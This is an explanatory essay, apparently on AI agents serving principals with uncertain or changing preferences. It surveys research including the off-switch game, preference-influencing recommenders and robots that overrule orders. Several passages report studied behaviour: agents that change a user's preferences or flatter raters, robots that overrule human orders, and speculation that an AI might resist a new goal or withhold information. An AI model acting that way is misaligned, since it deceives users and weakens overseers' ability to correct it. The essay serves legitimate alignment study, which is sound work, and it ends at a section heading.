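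More answers don't help, because someone who cared only about seeing their own parents would lean the same way on every question. A cleverer method doesn't help either, because when a priority cancels out like this, forced answers to single comparisons fit any weight below 1 on that priority.

If the cancellation is only partial, the agent may detect the priority but misread it. Suppose the principal wants slightly more than half of the visits to be with their own parents. That preference favours their own parents on each weekend considered alone, so the agent again books every visit with them, although the principal would have been happiest with one visit to each set of parents.

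These proofs cover cases where the principal has to choose. A principal who could say "undecided" might do so for every weekend, and the agent would then know that something was missing but not what it was. Flanigan and Si suggest that the agent ask people to describe their priorities in words and explain some of their answers, then interpret the comparisons with those priorities in mind. They haven't tested this, and the agent would still have to turn a phrase like "be fair to both families" into a formula. If it chose the wrong formula, it could misread every comparison that followed.

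## What if preferences change, or the questions themselves shape them?

The methods described so far treat a question as a way to discover a preference the principal already has. But some preferences seem to form only when someone asks about them, and the first answer then influences later ones. Others already exist when the agent learns them but change afterwards, sometimes because of what the agent does.

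### Choosing, pricing and rating

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest sum, such as a 90% chance of $10, and the other offered a smaller chance of a larger sum, such as a 10% chance of $90. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. An agent would therefore rank the safer bet first if it asked these people to choose and second if it asked them for prices, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the conflict.

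People may also rank options differently when they rate them separately than when they compare them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, while the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People judged the first candidate more favourably when they assessed the two separately, presumably because they had no idea whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. They preferred the second when they saw the two side by side. A principal who rates flats one at a time might likewise ignore an energy rating that would decide a direct comparison.

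### An arbitrary number and the answers that follow it

Ariely and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases.

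Students with above-median digits offered 57% to 107% more than those with below-median digits, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, even though they disagreed widely, and for no good reason, about how much each was worth.

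The students might have lacked information about the products, so the next experiment used something participants could sample in full. Its 132 participants listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant noise. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 39.8. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them didn't shrink over the nine rounds.

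A version with 90 people and noises ten times as long suggests where the orderly pattern comes from. Half priced the noises from shortest to longest, and half from longest to shortest.

| Length of noise | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

Judging by first answers alone, people priced a noise six times as long only $1.38 higher. Within each group, the difference was more than $3, because people adjusted each price to fit the ones they had already given.

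The first number people saw also kept its influence after they saw others. In another experiment, 44 people priced three different noises after seeing 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, or the same amounts in reverse. For the third noise, those who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 still asked for less (45 cents) than those who had started at 90 and just seen 10 (63 cents). If people had treated the numbers as information about the noise, the order shouldn't have mattered.

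### Weaker replications

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the 10-cent and 50-cent experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, about half the original effect, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). The 29% figure comes from capping answers above one dollar, as the original study did. Without the cap, the two averages were almost identical. The original experiment's data no longer exist, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

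Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their research blog Data Colada, that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of its prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and the results were compatible with either no effect or a sizable one.

Attempts to replicate the shopping experiment have also had mixed results. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found correlations of 0.12 to 0.29 between the arbitrary number and what people would pay for four products like the original ones, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Each extra dollar in the arbitrary number added an average of 19 cents to the offer across all six products. A 2012 replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had found no effect, and Yoon and colleagues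 could not explain the discrepancy by how the researchers recruited people or generated the numbers. They also note that field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds a large average effect, even after allowing for publication bias, but it covers numerical judgments of every kind, including factual ones. The effect on what people will pay is probably real but smaller than the 2003 figures, and it may be small when people shop in familiar surroundings. Few people rent flats often enough for the process to be familiar, so an agent helping them can't assume the effect will be small.

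### Why consistent answers don't prove an earlier preference

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. A price outside the range is easy to accept or refuse. Inside it, almost anything can sway the decision, but the person then remembers the answer and keeps later answers consistent with it.

The principal who was torn between flats A and B had such a range, from 50 to 200 euros a month for a commute ten minutes shorter. Suppose the agent first asks whether they would pay 150 euros, and they happen to say yes. They will then also agree to 120, since they have already agreed to more. If the agent had first asked about 75 euros and they had happened to say no, they would have refused 120.

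In both cases, the answers are transitive, stay the same when the agent repeats a question, and fit a Bradley-Terry model well. But B costs 100 euros more than A for each ten minutes saved, so the agent would choose B after the first conversation and A after the second. If a torn principal tossed a coin each time, their inconsistent answers would reveal their indecision, but a principal who remembers their earlier answers can repeat them and hide it.

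People can respond sensibly to prices without having stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 point that people who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product as its price rose.

Once the agent has asked someone a first question, it can't go back and start with a different one. It could vary the first question across people and measure the average effect, but this wouldn't show how any one person would have answered after a different start. Rankings may be more reliable than prices. In the experiment with the longer noises, people also ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus, and the arbitrary number had no detectable effect on where they put it. However, Maniadis and colleagues mention a sixth experiment in the original paper in which the effect appeared when people traded one experience for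 another without using money.

### What old answers are worth

Even an accurate answer can go out of date, as seems to have happened in the kidney studies, where models lost accuracy within two weeks. The agent then has to decide how much weight to give a few recent answers against many older ones.

Suppose the agent is estimating how far flat B leads flat A, and the lead is close to zero. With b = 1, the standard error from n answers is about 2/√n points. The agent has 400 relevant answers from last year, which give a standard error of 0.1 points, and 16 from this month, which give 0.5. If the lead has since moved up or down by a typical amount of s points, an estimate from the old answers will have a typical error of √(0.1² + s²) points.

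| Typical shift since last year | Error using old answers | Error using new answers | Error counting all answers equally | Error with the best weighting | Weight on the old estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 49% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.93 | 0.49 | 6% |

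After a typical shift of half a point, the 400 old answers are about as informative as 15 new ones. Collecting more of them last year would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 4/s² new answers, where s is the typical shift in points. That limit is 16 new answers for a shift of half a point and 4 for a shift of one point.

If the preference keeps drifting, the agent has to keep asking. Say it asks 12 questions a week while the lead moves at random by about 0.1 points a week. Averaging the answers from the last k weeks leaves a squared error of 4/(12k) from noisy answers and about 0.01k/3 from drift. The total is lowest when k is about 10, with a typical error of 0.26 points. With four times as many questions, the best window shrinks to five weeks and the error falls only to 0.18. Halving the error takes 16 times as many questions, compared with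 four times as many when the preference is fixed.

These figures are for an agent that knows how fast the preference changes. If it underestimates the speed, it will keep trusting old answers after the principal has changed their mind.

### When the preference is different every round

A changing preference is less of a problem when the principal can signal the current one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* covers this case. Suppose the principal needs a room for a different work trip each week, caring most about price on some trips and quiet on others. In each round, the principal takes an action, such as sending a search term, and the agent responds by booking a room. As in any assistance game, only the principal sees the preference, and both receive the same reward, which here is between 0 and 1.

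Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the principal and agent with the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight. One rule tells the principal which term to send for each preference, and the other tells the agent which room to book for each term. Together the rules work like a code, which can stay the same while the preferences vary. Finding a good code is hard because even five preferences, five terms and five rooms allow almost ten million pairs of rules.

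The paper defines assistance regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (total reward actually earned)

and sets α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best code would earn 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds, the pair is measured against 5,057. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

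Regret against this reduced target grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or roughly as √T if the principal and agent agree beforehand how a sequence of actions will signal a new rule. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 and 100 respectively, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. In both cases, the average regret per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The loss grows at the slower rate only if the principal rarely changes what their actions mean and the agent adapts quickly when they do. The agent adapts using standard methods for tracking a best response that changes over time. Their regret grows roughly as √(Tp), where T is the number of rounds and p is the number of stretches during which the best response stays the same. Over 10,000 rounds, √(Tp) is 100 for a single stretch and 1,000 for 100 stretches.

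The principal's part is much more demanding. They must know their current preference exactly, remember all the earlier ones, know what every combination of actions would be worth, and run an algorithm on all of this to decide what to signal. Someone who is unsure what they want this week can't supply the exact current preference that the algorithm needs.

The proofs also assume that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what an agent can learn if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play. So the guarantee doesn't cover a principal whose preferences depend on what the agent previously asked or booked.

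### Which preferences should the agent serve?

An agent may find it easier to change what the principal wants than to get them what they want now. If quiet flats are scarce, it could keep showing the principal lively streets until they stopped minding noise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this as a planning problem in which the agent's actions can change the principal's reward function as well as the world. Different reward functions may then favour different behaviour, and the designer has to decide which one counts.

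In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He would score each showing at −100 before becoming a believer and +100 afterwards.

Suppose the agent scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracies gives a running total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained for long-term engagement pursue roughly this goal, because they count each click as the user makes it. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can switch from one reward function to a second but not back. An agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch if the person's average reward would eventually be higher after it than it could ever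 be without it.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if the agent learned those preferences before he became a believer. If it learned them afterwards, the agent will keep him a believer and convert him again if he loses interest, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because a believer will keep asking for more of the same.

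An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can also be rewarded for influence the person comes to regret. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he scores every step of it at −10.

One reason to satisfy a person's final preferences is that people often judge an experience more accurately once it is over. But final preferences also give the agent the most freedom to influence what the person wants. Bob approves of his conversion afterward, so converting him is the best policy even for an agent that plans only one step ahead. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health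 leaves her more satisfied than nagging her, and she ends up content with her fast food.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. A model can get good ratings by flattering them or by hiding problems with its answer. The resemblance is loose, and the paper says all its comparisons with existing systems rely on simplifications.

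The paper also considers five other targets.

| What the agent aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| What the person would have wanted at each point if the agent had done nothing | It can't help the person improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| What the person currently wants, with a ban on altering how their preferences would have developed | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
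| What the person wants at the next step only | It makes the agent less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| An efficient policy that every preference the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

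Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem in every case. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Converting Bob is the opposite case, because the loss comes first and the reward comes later.

Under incomplete preferences, a person prefers one option to another only if all their reward functions agree. The last target in the table applies this rule across time, and it is cautious for the same reason: it requires agreement. Bob's preferences before and after his conversion conflict over every showing, so the agent may never show him anything.

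### Can a better model avoid the choice?

Carroll and colleagues argue that an agent can better predict how Bob will change if it treats his state of mind as one more fact about the world and plans as usual, but that this doesn't settle whether his earlier or later self should judge the result.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the agent changed Bob's preferences by illegitimate means, and so whether his later preferences should count. The same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until a trainer gets them into the habit, and then loves it. Most people would welcome that influence, and a tutor or therapist who never changed anyone's preferences would be of little use. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone can't always identify the right target, so the designer needs some outside view of which influences are acceptable.

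The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change, and they do so without a theory of which wishes should count. It suggests that an agent could aim for trade-offs most people would accept instead of a provably best policy, but it doesn't test such an agent.

The experiments on arbitrary numbers make the strictest of these targets harder to apply than the paper's examples suggest. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any departure from how the person's preferences would have developed without the agent. If an opening question about 150 euros helps set how much the principal will pay for a shorter commute, then asking it is influence, and an agent banned from influencing preferences couldn't ask it. Saying nothing wouldn't leave the preference untouched either, since the first rent the principal saw on a listings site could have had the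 same effect.

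## When should the agent act, ask or defer to a principal who may be wrong?

An agent that finds a promising flat can sign the lease, reject it, or show the flat to the principal and let them decide. Letting the principal decide never leads to a worse result if they know exactly what they want. If they might choose wrongly, the agent has to weigh their chance of a mistake against its own.

### The off-switch game

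Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot would leave its off switch working in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act immediately, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the same game describes any agent that can hand a decision to a person.

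A human who knows U and never errs allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting for the human's decision therefore yields U when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the robot does at least as well as it would by acting immediately or switching itself off. It avoids the expected loss from bad actions that it would risk by acting, and keeps the expected gain from good ones that it would give up by switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

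In the flat search, let signing a lease be worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Signing immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. Deferring to a principal who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the principal has an error rate of e, they turn down some good flats and accept some bad ones, and deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the agent is 90% sure the flat is good, signing yields 8 and deferring yields 9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should defer only if the principal would be wrong less often than the agent.

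| Probability that the lease is good | Best result without the principal | Result of deferring | Deferring wins if the error rate is below | The same if asking costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (drop the flat) | 3 − 10e | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 − 10e | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5 − 10e | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 | never |

The last column accounts for the principal's time and effort. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages take time or effort, an agent that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a human who never errs.

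Unequal stakes change the limits. Wängberg and colleagues' formula allows for any gains and losses, and for different error rates on good and bad actions. If a good lease is worth 5 points and a bad one −30, an agent that is 90% sure the lease is good expects 1.5 points from signing. Deferring to a principal with error rate e yields 4.5 − 7.5e, which is better only if e is below 0.4. The limit is back at 0.4, although the agent is as confident as in the last row of the table, because signing a bad lease now loses far more points.

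### What kind of mistakes does the principal make?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a human who makes mistakes, using the Bradley-Terry formula to model that person's choice between allowing the action and switching the robot off. Such a person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With b set to 1, they would almost never misjudge a lease worth +10 or −10.

An unsure principal can be wrong when a lot is at stake. Someone who has never lived above a bar might misjudge a flat above one four times in ten, even if living there would make them miserable. The agent therefore needs to know how reliable this principal is on this kind of question, which it can't learn from their average error rate on earlier questions about rent.

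The paper's extreme case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

Even someone who reasons perfectly may lack information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent doesn't know this, but it knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

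| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the person does best to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which yields 1 point on average. The pair gets 1.75 points if the agent runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new, because old code does little harm on the wrong computer. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the best agent defer less often, since the pair may then be able to coordinate in a new way.

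The flat search has the same structure if the principal knows their own taste and the agent knows the building. But a principal may still be discovering their taste, and the game has no move that lets them learn more about it.

### An agent can be too unsure

An agent is willing to defer because it is unsure about U. If U follows a bell curve with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10, deferring to a perfect principal adds 3.1 points to what the agent could achieve alone. With a standard deviation of 2, it adds only 0.2.

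For a principal who errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of deferring when the agent's belief is a bell curve:

(variance of U) × (average slope) − |average of U| × (probability that the principal overrules the agent)

The slope is how much more likely the principal is to allow the action when its value rises by one point. If the principal decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero, so only the loss from random overruling remains.

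Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how unsure the agent should be in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy signal of the human's preference. Average value was highest when the robot was exactly as unsure as the signal warranted. Making it more unsure strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it achieved, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The lease example shows why. If the principal is wrong 20% of the time, an agent that should be 90% sure but acts as if it were 60% sure will defer and get 7 points instead of 8. An agent that should be 60% sure but believes it is 90% sure will sign and get 2 points instead of 4, so overconfidence is the worse mistake in this example. With a hundred flats on the market, an agent that disregards what it has learned also won't know which one to show, and the principal can only turn down flats they see.

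Benavoli and colleagues show that an agent can easily end up with too little doubt about what a person wants. In 1,000 simulations, an agent learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of those preferences, but it sometimes did when it kept track of its uncertainty, even by a rough method.

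The analysis also covers people who can't tell two options apart and people with several competing utilities. If the agent is certain and the difference is too small for the person to notice, deferring is always the worse choice. With competing utilities, the earlier conclusions hold only where one action beats another on every utility. Otherwise the actions can't be compared and the agent has no best move, as when some of a principal's utility functions rank flat A higher and others rank flat B higher.

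### Should the agent overrule mistaken orders?

An agent that defers accepts the principal's answer, but it could instead ask and then decide for itself. At an error rate of 45%, deferring in the first lease example yields 1.5 points, less than the 2 from signing immediately. An agent that treats the answer as evidence still gets 2, because it would sign even after a refusal, which lowers its belief that the lease is good only from 60% to 55%. If errors are independent, it would take three refusals in a row to stop the agent from signing.

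*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies agents like this. In each round, a human orders an action. The robot infers from all the orders so far how much weight the human gives to each feature of an action. It then takes the action that looks best under those weights, even if the human ordered a different one. The researchers measure the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns compared with obeying every order.

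If the robot has the right model of the human, the best policy does at least as well as always obeying, and it obeys every order only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow an order only when it is the best one available. The robot eventually gains more from using its own judgment when the human errs more, because there are more mistakes to correct. But this gain takes longer to build up because each order is weaker evidence of what the human wants, which leaves the robot with less basis for its own judgment at the start.

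A wrong value of b does not harm a robot using the weights that make the orders most probable, because the robot still ranks the actions the same way. A wrong b can harm the policy that is best under a correct model, because that policy also relies on prior beliefs, and the assumed b determines how much they count.

Leaving out a feature can reverse the advantage. A principal might tell the agent to take a flat that is more expensive, noisier and further from work than another because it has a lift and the other doesn't. If the agent doesn't record lifts, and assumes that nobody wants higher rent, more noise or a longer commute, no set of weights can explain the order, so the agent will treat it as a mistake and overrule it. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and could end up doing worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with unnecessary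 features obeyed more often and still eventually reached the full advantage.

A robot that picks the most probable weights will agree with any single order that some set of weights can explain. Milli and colleagues use this to check whether a robot is missing a feature. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and calculated, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing that order alone. If it often would have chosen differently, it was probably missing a feature, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

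The check doesn't cover a principal who is unsure, because the human in the model knows the weights and the weights never change. An agent might assume a fixed preference and an error rate of 20%. If the principal asks for quiet rooms ten times, tries one, and then starts asking for lively streets, they would have to ask for lively streets ten times before the agent's belief returned to 50%. Until then, the agent would treat the principal's best-informed orders as mistakes and overrule them. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

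### When the goal leaves something out

An agent can also do harm while following its instructions exactly, because the instructions omit something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a principal who cares about several attributes of the world but can mention only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent eventually has to take them from the unmentioned attributes to improve the mentioned ones.

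In one paper's example, the designer of a recommendation service values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer tells the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total rises until it reaches its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system keeps going until the first two scores reach 7.1 and the others fall to zero, which leaves a total of 14.1, lower than at the start.

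The loss in this example has a limit, because pushing a score below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under certain conditions. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes and each further improvement to an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses. Pursuing any fixed goal that omits an attribute then eventually lowers utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

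In a flat search, the first savings on rent may mean giving up only a balcony, while later ones mean damp walls and broken heating. Legal minimum standards limit how bad the flat can get. An agent that could also bargain away the principal's notice period, deposit and right to repairs could do more harm.

The principal can prevent much of the loss by revising the goal as the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In their example, sensitivity is 0.5 at a score of 1 and 0.07 at a score of 7, so the principal should mention revenue and engagement first. When all scores reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and the principal should stop the system. If the principal keeps mentioning the attributes with the highest sensitivities, each short step is an improvement until those sensitivities are equal. If the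 agent can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the principal can mention the most and least sensitive attributes each time, and the process ends at the best possible state.

These guarantees require a lot of the principal, who must know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including those they haven't mentioned, and step in before the agent has gone too far. The agent also must not waste resources. If it might, the only safe instruction is to switch it off before it starts.

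A principal who has never lived with noise won't know that their satisfaction has become most sensitive to quiet until they have slept badly for a while, and by then the agent may have signed the lease. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the case of principals who are uncertain about their own preferences to future work.

### What contracts do about gaps

Employers and clients have long faced the same problem, because no contract can cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares incomplete contracts with reward functions. Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, writing more terms takes effort, and courts couldn't verify some terms. Designers of reward functions also overlook things, and they don't yet have methods to specify some of what they want.

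Other gaps are deliberate, because parties who expect to learn more may do better to leave a term open and renegotiate later. The same applies to an unsure principal, who could only guess at the value of quiet today. But the first contract sets the terms for negotiating the second. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that an advanced AI system might likewise resist a new goal, or withhold information to preserve the old one.

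Economists have also found that it can be better to weaken rewards for easily measured work, so that the agent doesn't neglect work that is harder to measure. For the flat search, this suggests that the agent shouldn't focus on saving the last ten euros of rent if it can't measure how pleasant a home is.

Courts and social norms fill many of the remaining gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker knows that people would blame them for breaking the vase, but wouldn't mind if the boxes held urgently needed medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn.

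An agent could use norms of this kind to rule out a flat with no heating, but not to decide whether ten minutes of commuting are worth 50 euros or 200, because reasonable people differ on that, and this is what the principal is unsure about.

### When is an imperfect agent good enough?

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to an AI agent. They conclude that it depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what options it has that the principal lacks (its "reach").

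Delegating every possible decision requires almost complete agreement between the principal and the agent. If they have the same values, the principal must be willing to adopt the agent's expectations, so if they learn that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, they must expect that too. If their values may differ, the agent must share any preference between two actions that the principal would have after learning what the agent believes and wants.

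Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she would open it, for an average of 2 points. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he chooses. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would earn her an average of 2.33. But he values every outcome either 4 points more or 3 points less than she does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes he should leave shut and leaves shut boxes he should open. His choices then earn her an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself. The paper's scores make the gap look much wider, mainly because its total leaves out two of Bob's good decisions.

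But a principal can gain by delegating to an agent with access to better options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can access three boxes, while he can access those and two better ones. If each is equally likely to face any box they can access, Alice gets 0.67 points on average and Bob gets 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if he kept a point for himself each time.

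Herrmann and colleagues suggest that if decisions recur and the stakes are low, the principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm settled on the better choice. They consider trial and error less suitable for a single decision with serious consequences.

The framework assumes that the principal has a definite utility function. Without one, there may be no answer to whether delegating is better. A principal who would otherwise toss a coin between flats A and B could delegate to an agent that always picks B. On average, this gains half a point under the commute-minded function and loses half a point under the rent-minded one. But if the agent has access to an unadvertised flat at 950 euros, on a quiet street 20 minutes from work, that flat scores higher than A and B under both functions. The principal can then delegate without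 first deciding how much their time is worth.

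## How well do current AI assistants serve users who have not decided what they want?

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find them a flat and doesn't mention noise. If they know they need quiet, their goal is only unstated, and one question will reveal it. If they have never lived with noise, that part of their goal is unformed, and the same question will get a guess or "not sure". Researchers have tested assistants in both situations, usually with a second language model playing the user.

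### Goals that users have but don't state

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can uncover preferences that a user has not stated. In one task, GPT-4o played a user with a question, such as where to eat in Mumbai, and one to three fixed preferences that it revealed only when asked. The assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, the assistant wrote a full answer, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether that answer met every preference. If it did, the conversation ended.

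The four assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models that newer ones now outperform. The table gives the range of their success rates.

| Topic | One preference | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
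| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The order of the questions affected how soon the assistant learned a preference. GPT-4o-mini began with general questions and learned from its third question that one user avoided spicy food, while Qwen asked about regional dishes and festivals and learned this only from its fifth. But the most common errors came after the assistant had found a preference, when it either contradicted the preference later in the conversation or applied it only in part.

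The success rates may be too high. Three other models checked the judge's work and rated it as following its instructions in only 74% of conversations. Because a single accepted answer counts as success, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers would pass about 40% of the assistants that gave ten bad answers in a row.

The assistants did much better on a text summarising task when Tsaknakis and colleagues let the simulated user comment on a draft instead of answering the question. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. This user knew exactly what was wrong with each draft, but someone who hasn't decided what they want may not.

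A user may also leave something out because they are wrong about what the agent knows. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a person who tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to charge a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the person's current account, leaving them with overdraft fees.

The researchers turned this situation into planning puzzles. Each model saw the person's stated goals, the plan the person expected, and how the person's beliefs about the world differed from reality. It then had to list everything the person wanted. No model asked a question, but the prompt had told them to name the goals directly. Qwen3.5-27B did best, finding between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It listed all the hidden goals without adding false ones in only 15% to 56%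 of puzzles. When the researchers told the models to question a simulated person first, results improved greatly for some types of puzzle but not all.

Even users who eventually give complete instructions often spread them over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including coding and mathematics, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, attempt a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution when they should have revised it in response to later messages. The simulated users never changed their minds, and a user who did would give the assistant even more to correct.

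An agent can also learn to plan without being told the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in an assistance game set in Minecraft, where a person and an agent construct a building together, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead using a neural network. In this version the network also predicts the person's next actions and the reward, so the agent can plan while unsure of the goal. It did better than agents trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and in a study with people it significantly reduced the number of actions they took to finish a building. As in other assistance games, the person knows the goal from the start.

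### Helping a user form a goal

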